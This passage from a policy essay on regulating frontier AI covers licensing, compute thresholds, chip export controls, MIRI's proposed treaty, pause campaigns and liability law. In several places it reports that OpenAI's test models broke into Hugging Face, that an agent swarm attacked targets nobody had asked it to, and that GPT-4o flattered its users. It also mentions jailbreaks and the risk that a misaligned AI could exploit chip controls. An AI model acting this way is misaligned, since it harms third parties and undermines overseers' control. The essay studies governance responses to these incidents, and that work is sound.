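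Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that safety is a property of the model, argued in June 2023 that licensing would not keep dangerous models out of circulation. The cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling, so more people can do it, including people who ignore the law. They also thought licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one would spread to many products. That same year, Neel Guha and his colleagues, mostly at Stanford, examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and audits. They doubted that regulators had the technical tools or the institutions to make such schemes work, and warned that rules can conflict with other public goals, such as competition.

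Older licensed industries give mixed evidence. In 1962 Congress made American drug companies prove that new medicines worked before selling them. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that tighter drug regulation had badly damaged the research productivity of smaller companies, while larger ones stayed productive and gained sales as their small competitors weakened. Critics of AI licensing predict that it would likewise weaken small companies and help large ones.

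Banking looks different. More than a hundred new American banks opened each year before the financial crisis, but fewer than two a year opened from 2009 to 2013, and many people blamed new regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated in 2016 that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without the new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Drugs are probably the closer comparison, since a frontier developer, like a drug company, would have to pay for tests of each new product. But most current AI proposals would exempt small companies, which the 1962 law did not.

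The behaviour of the large developers also fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument, because if licences protected them, they should still be asking for licences. Instead, Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". By then OpenAI had also lobbied against California's SB 1047, which had no licensing requirement. But companies can have other selfish reasons for supporting regulation. The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would both override some state laws, and a large developer might accept a modest federal rule in exchange for that.

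### What the agency would have to be able to measure

An agency can refuse a dangerous model only if it can recognise one. Anderljung and colleagues said in 2023 that the available tests were at an early stage. They wanted tests that worked the same way on every model, relied as little as possible on the tester's judgement and strongly indicated whether a model was dangerous. They expected controllability to be harder to test than dangerous capabilities, so a licensing agency would be least sure about misalignment.

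The dispute over Fable 5 shows that the problem remains. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the model's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a very broad range of requests. Within days of the launch, the US government decided that a narrower jailbreak was reason enough to restrict the model. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

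A workable standard would have to state how much dangerous help a jailbroken model may give, and compared with what. Anthropic compared Fable with models already on the market. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if each new model may be about as dangerous as the last, the permitted level of danger can rise a little with every release.

Legislators disagree about who should do the testing. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful ones. Either way, the testers would need the companies to provide versions of the model without its safeguards, records of its training, and staff who could explain unexpected results. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that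 it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

Anderljung and colleagues also expected that future safety standards might require developers to use the best available alignment techniques. A licence would then make some in-house technical fixes compulsory, and the agency would need a way to tell whether they had worked. Otherwise it would have to refuse models on weak evidence, as Anthropic believes the government did in June, or approve them on the developer's word.

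## Limits on computing power

A licensing agency would have to judge how dangerous a model is, which nobody can yet do reliably. Limits on computing power, or compute, avoid much of this difficulty because officials can count how much compute is used. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Developers of the largest models use more than 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) FLOPs in training.

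### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The group included OpenAI employees and researchers from GovAI and several universities. They compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, which developers also need. Copying data and algorithms costs almost nothing, but chips are physical objects.

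Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to regulate. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies. When the group wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print their finest circuits.

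Governments can also control the training of AI models more easily than their use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a copy of it can run on a few, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Once someone steals a copy or the developer publishes one, governments are unlikely to find every machine that runs it.

### Thresholds in law, and how quickly they age

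Most laws that mention compute use it only to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure, as SB 1047 would have. Above these thresholds, the developer mostly has to assess its own model and report on it, so most of the safety work stays inside the company.

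Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at half its top speed. A developer would need about 13,000 H100s running for three months to reach 10²⁶ operations, and at 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $400 million.

The figure ages because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the average saving at threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls like this:

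| Years of progress | FLOP needed | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 18 |

If a model only just met the American threshold, an equally capable one trained a year later would fall below it, and in the third year such a model would fall below the European threshold too. Progress could be much faster. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at sixtyfold about 220 chips would be enough after one year.

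How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Sastry and colleagues note that the most capable models will still take the most compute as long as larger training runs keep improving capabilities. A legislator who wants to regulate only the leading companies can therefore raise the threshold as those companies' training runs grow. But if the aim is to regulate any model with a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall every year and will cover more and smaller developers. A fixed threshold would soon be out of date for either purpose. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

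Developers can also spend compute after training. Since 2024 they have sold models that reason at length before answering hard questions, and these models often do better with more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in run-time compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual compute at run time, which is four tenfold increases. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, the model could perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training used a tenth of the European threshold.

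Ord adds that many current methods reach a plateau beyond which extra compute does not help. However, developers were quickly improving them, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The extra compute also makes each answer expensive, so fewer people could use such a model at once. Legislators could try to regulate run-time compute too, but *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that greater efficiency would weaken that limit in the same way. A developer can also train an existing model further for a particular purpose, typically with less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

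### Chip export controls in December 2026

The United States has limited compute most forcefully by refusing to sell chips to China, though not consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

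Chinese companies also rented computing time on chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries imported large numbers of American chips and sold computing time on them to customers in China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 chips. Running at half speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training computation above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer could therefore train such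 a model while staying under the American limit.

The rule may also fail a legal challenge because, like the June order against Anthropic's models, it raises doubt about the department's authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to grant it that authority.

Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators agreed in early December to put three bills into the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, including those made by ASML and other foreign companies. The Chip Security Act would require exported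 AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring stocks of them.

Smuggling is the most obvious weakness of these controls. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add it to a list of companies that face export restrictions until November 2026. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow, and that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, so even a tiny share of the world's total could be dangerous. Efficiency gains reduce the number of chips a smuggler would need.

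Opponents also argue that the controls create the competition they are meant to prevent. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He thinks the same is happening with chips, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. It is unclear how much the controls contributed to this increase, since China had its own reasons to want domestic chips. But if he is right, export controls make compute harder to govern, because governing it depends on having few suppliers. The Match Act partly addresses this, because Huawei needs advanced machines to make good chips.

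Fear of misaligned AI had little to do with most of these measures. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the bills' momentum to the Democrats' election victory and a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. The controls restrict which countries' companies can train large models but do not limit what OpenAI and Anthropic train. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule requires licences for chips going to five more countries but exempts recipients with American headquarters, though they must report monthly.

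### Checking what chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether someone is using it to train a forbidden model. Anyone enforcing a limit on training would need to see some of what the chips are doing, ideally without reading the data.

Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to build limits into the hardware. Manufacturers could slow communication between chips outside an approved group, to stop anyone joining thousands of them into a training cluster. A chip could hold a digital licence that a regulator renews, and stop working when the licence expires. More speculatively, chips could require electronic signatures from several parties before starting a very large training run, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. All of these would let somebody switch off other people's computers. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even a misaligned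 AI system, might exploit such a mechanism, and that governments might abuse it.

The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms that resist tampering by a capable state. Until then, they propose using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Inspectors could also rerun some of a data centre's declared computing jobs to verify the declarations. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

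### MIRI's proposed treaty

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that MIRI turned from alignment research to policy because it fears that companies will build advanced AI before solving critical safety problems. MIRI's draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say that fear of misalignment is the main reason for the treaty. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was made for a similar reason.

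The United States and China would lead the agreement and enforce these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

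The ceiling is low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Companies could keep running their existing models, and a technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At half speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt its AI development.

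Efficiency gains are an even bigger problem for this plan than for a reporting threshold. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be feasible or desirable. They therefore propose banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without the ban the limit would probably fail within a few years.

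Other failures are harder to repair. Developers might learn to spread a large training run over many small, unmonitored clusters, or a government might hide chips at a military site. The cap also comes too late if someone has already trained a dangerous model, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and, as Barnett notes, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

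### What a cap on compute misses

MIRI's proposal is strong evidence against the claim that the misalignment framing steers people toward fixes inside AI companies. Its supporters see misalignment as the problem, yet they ask governments to stop the companies' largest training runs. Officials could enforce the ban without knowing whether a model is aligned or how to test for it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what trained systems can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. The companies' technical work becomes important again later, because one suggested condition for lifting the ban is several years of success in solving alignment problems.

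Critics can reply that a compute threshold still treats the model as the source of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a mistake and attribute the search for such a threshold to it. Ord, who is not opposed to thresholds, describes their aim as regulating "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A training limit applies equally to a model whether it helps doctors or helps a criminal write phishing emails. It also misses specialised models, some of which can be dangerous with little compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

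A cap could also create new problems. Under MIRI's treaty, companies that had already trained large models could keep selling them, while newcomers could not legally train anything comparable, which would severely entrench the existing companies. Sastry and colleagues worry that controlling compute would give governments more power over an increasingly important resource. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse parts of their plan, but they think a few people controlling superintelligence would be worse.

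Rules on use apply only once someone is using a model, but a developer can lose control of one during testing. Under MIRI's ceiling, OpenAI almost certainly could not have trained the models that broke into Hugging Face. But the ceiling would do little to prevent flattery like GPT-4o's, since a company could produce the same fault by training a much smaller model on its users' approval.

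## Campaigns to halt frontier development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty on training compute, now campaigns for a worldwide halt. It spent most of its history doing alignment research, and few organisations have worried about misalignment for longer. This suggests that worry about misalignment does not by itself lead people toward technical fixes inside companies.

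### Why MIRI stopped relying on research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) describes several changes of plan since then, including an engineering-heavy research programme that began in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

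MIRI began putting policy and communications ahead of research in 2023. In January 2024 it explained that it had become more pessimistic about research, seeing very little chance that alignment researchers would advance fast enough to save humanity from extinction, and more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on the magazine's site for a week. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone present how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

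The second reason seems to have mattered a great deal. Soares had given up on the main research programme in 2020, but the institute spent the next two years looking for other plans. It had thought an international ban would be so hard to achieve that even research looked more promising. It turned to governments once they seemed willing to listen.

MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them from malicious or careless users. If governments won't go that far, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. MIRI wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

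In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, the institute said more bluntly that it aimed to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". It set up a communications team and a Technical Governance Team, whose members wrote the draft treaty. A member of the communications staff wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and that its charity status limited its work in Washington. According to its end-of-year update, MIRI had enough money at the end of 2024 for about two years. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

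Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the 2024 strategy. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and should do technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

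### Demands for a pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, ran the best-known pause campaign. In a March 2023 open letter, it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The companies ignored it, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*.

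Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, whereas Elon Musk had been the only leader of an AI company to sign the pause letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the statement emphasised extinction more than the pause letter had but did not call for any restrictions. Critics of the misalignment framing can fairly say that in 2023 the three executives were willing to endorse the diagnosis as long as it came without external constraints.

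Campaigners have since asked for more:

| Campaign | What should stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| FLI letter (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| FLI statement (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| MIRI | Frontier development worldwide | People understand the systems far better and can secure them |
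| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general-purpose systems, by treaty | Developers know how to make them safe |
| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence, by international agreement | No date |
| Irreplaceable | All frontier development | Congress has had time to write good laws |

PauseAI relies heavily on volunteers and street protests, while ControlAI lobbies legislators. The Center for AI Safety's political arm supports safety legislation, including California's SB 1047, which it co-sponsored, but does not campaign for a halt.

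Most of these campaigns propose a halt that could end only after more technical work, because somebody would have to learn how to make AI safe before scientists could agree that it was. But the companies would no longer decide when that work was good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than their campaign suggests. They think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should first find ways to make human beings more intelligent.

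Some politicians have taken up the demand. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a licensing department and pause advanced AI development until that department exists, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face, so the law might cover existing systems, depending on how regulators combined the criteria. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, reportedly plans another that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November 2026, wants to ban both superintelligence and this kind of self-improvement.

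### Whether fear of misalignment points to companies

MIRI and its allies are about as worried as anyone about misalignment, and they ask for the remedies that leave the least to AI companies. This suggests that people favor fixes inside the companies because they believe that alignment can be solved in time and that the companies now building frontier models are the ones to solve it. People who fear misalignment but don't believe this may call for a ban. In the online discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, a commenter who defended it wrote that without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, they would "indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention."

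MIRI's history is limited evidence for this, because the institute had no frontier model or customers to lose and its own leaders considered its research programme a failure. An alignment team at Anthropic that lost hope would have to give up far more. Beliefs can also match jobs because people who think alignment is hopeless are unlikely to apply to work on it.

Another commenter was hopeful about alignment but favored independent research, which doesn't have to happen inside companies. The commenter thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches. The commenter compared the field to nineteenth-century physics, whose leading figures spent decades looking for the ether (the medium they thought carried light) because they were committed to the wrong concepts. The commenter therefore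 thought the field's failures so far were weak evidence about whether alignment is possible. The commenter wanted more people to develop their own ideas, and worried about a push toward both policy work and established research agendas.

A better test is to look at people who fear misalignment but still work at AI companies. More than a thousand of them signed a letter in July 2026.

### The employees' letter

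The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

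The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Companies could keep training models as fast as they liked in the meantime, which may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Those who signed included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team before joining Anthropic. By one count based on LinkedIn figures, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic also has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three, so worry about AI and willingness to ask for outside limits seem to go together even inside the industry.

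*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public comments that seventy of the signatories left on the letter's website. Some sound as alarmed as MIRI. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that nobody yet knows how to keep systems smarter than people under human control, and called building them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international governance. David Clyde, who works on OpenAI's largest training runs, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. These people can't be staying because they are confident that their employers will solve alignment in time.

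The comments suggest another belief that keeps worried people in their jobs, that stopping alone achieves little. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Somebody who thinks this way can keep working while asking a government to restrain every company at once. But the signatories were explaining why they signed, and few explained why they stay. Pay, habit, or the wish to make a dangerous project a little safer from inside may also play a part. At least one signatory, Jacob Coxon, did leave. He signed as an Anthropic employee, and by mid-September he had resigned and publicly warned about the danger.

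Other signatories were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new powers would not be "expansive or excessive". The letter's wording fit both groups' views, and Soares objected to that in a clause-by-clause criticism that Mowshowitz quotes. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean break-ins like the recent one, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He also thought that security measures and oversight, two things the letter proposed to buy time for, would be useless against a superintelligence that could improve itself.

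People less worried than Soares complained that the letter asked for too much, or asked the wrong people. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of regulatory capture and naivety about China, and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The last complaint is only partly fair, because if one company stopped, its competitors would keep working. But any of these companies could have slowed down a little, or published the conditions under which it would stop, without waiting for government action.

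The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the signatories' reasoning and found evidence for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. It thought the resulting acceleration and its dangers were less well understood, but still considered some preparation worthwhile. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters outside the companies, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start with American regulation than to wait for an international agreement.

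### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

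Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could hardly act on their own, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI would use the time differently, because it doubts that a year or two would be nearly enough.

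His plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do this even if its competitors did not. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. Companies would continue to do the alignment work throughout.

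Sam Altman and Musk supported him, but the US and Chinese governments did not. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The plan needed both governments, so it had little chance after that, although the two countries agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

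On 30 November, Amodei (2026) answered some of his critics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that under a halt, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that everyone would lose its benefits. He also wrote, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", a belief that MIRI lost, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei thinks a careful company at the front of the field can improve the others' practices, because they copy its safety methods and compete for the same recruits. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in it.

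In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if it were wrong. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a halt comes from fear of competitors and how much from confidence in alignment. If fear of competitors is the main reason, a verifiable treaty might change his mind.

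Amodei is confident in alignment, but he now asks for strong external constraints. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants regulators to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would have to persuade a federal judge first. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work, and would let an agency extend the wait. An agency would set capability thresholds, rather than a cap on compute, and stop any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. He left the hardest part, choosing the values for those thresholds, to the agency.

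Anthropic's voluntary measures are milder. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and is moving more than a hundred technical staff into safety and related work, in addition to dozens already moved. It is also testing a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. He described these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them as easily as it dropped its pledge to pause. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") reports that Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November.

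The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September essay, Karpf (2026) argued that every part of the plan benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise it whenever it became inconvenient. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. The November proposals partly address these criticisms, since Anthropic could not revise a law, but they don't address Karpf's broader objection that an industry should not design its own regulation.

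### Money, publicity and redress

Campaigns for a halt have little money compared with the companies. AP reports that Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Karpf says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that rate, a seven-figure budget would pay about 3 to 25 junior employees for a year, far fewer people than Anthropic is moving into safety work. FLI has more money than most of these groups, because in 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it assets then worth over $600 million, but it also works on other risks.

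Public opinion may help small campaigns make up for some of this. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That isn't the same as wanting a halt, and campaigning doesn't explain all of the concern, since many voters are angrier about data centres than about superintelligence.

Some critics think campaigners' warnings serve as advertising for AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender called FLI's 2023 letter a "hot mess", partly because, as *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms* reports, she thought such talk of doom made AI companies seem much more powerful than they are. The market's reaction to Amodei's November essay is slight evidence for this view. He mentioned that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi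 News. Anthropic's shares rose 5%. One day's prices prove little, especially as Anthropic had been on the stock market for only about a week. Bender's objection also fits Amodei better than it fits MIRI, because investors would have little reason to welcome a worldwide ban on a company's product, however powerful the ban made that product sound.

The campaigns also offer little to people whom AI has already harmed. FLI's 2025 statement asks for a ban on superintelligence, which would not help the families suing OpenAI over a chatbot that was far from superintelligent. Even a complete halt to frontier development would leave existing chatbots in use and would not compensate anyone. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation, and that legislation could include compensation. But the pause would have to come first, and Congress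 finds it much harder to agree on a pause than on a right to sue.

In November, Amodei paid more attention to redress than most halt campaigners do in their main demands. He wrote that new safety rules should not weaken existing liability law, and that a company that follows them should still have to pay for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care. Karpf doesn't trust Amodei to design the rules, but he also wants companies to pay for the harm their products do. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive now, without waiting for a treaty or a new department.

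## Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law lets injured people claim money from whoever caused the injury. It may also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Liability avoids the main difficulty a licensing agency would face, which is judging a model before its release. But a company can pay only what it has, and the harms that worry safety advocates most could cost more than any company is worth.

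### What a victim has to prove

Tort law deals with harm that people do to each other outside contracts. Most tort claims over accidents are for negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury by that failure.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss it would prevent, and P is the probability of that loss without it. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $2 million and would remove a 1-in-100 chance of a $500 million accident. The test is worth $5 million, so the developer ought to run it. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the test would be worth only $500,000. The developer could skip it without being at fault, and if the accident happened,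 the victims would bear the loss.

Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which weakens a developer's argument that it could not have foreseen the harm its model caused by behaving unexpectedly. Since the Hugging Face breach, no frontier developer can easily deny knowing that an agent under test might break into someone else's computers. The developer has a better argument if nobody knew how to prevent the harm, since no company can yet guarantee what a frontier model will do. The claimant then has to identify a precaution that the developer could reasonably have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm.

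Claimants can sometimes make their case without explaining the model. In a case about GPT-4o's flattery, they could point to the testers whose doubts OpenAI overrode. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the Hugging Face breach came from "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That explanation would settle little in court, because a jury would want to know why the models could reach the internet and who had switched off the safeguards. Critics of the misalignment framing want people to ask the same questions.

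Product liability concerns what a company sold rather than how carefully it behaved. Claims usually allege a defective design or a missing warning. In many American states, a claimant who alleges a defective design has to describe a reasonable alternative that would have been safer at an acceptable cost. For a car's fuel tank, an engineer can draw a better design. For a language model, the claimant might have to show that different training data or reward signals would have produced a safer model, and usually only the developer can test this.

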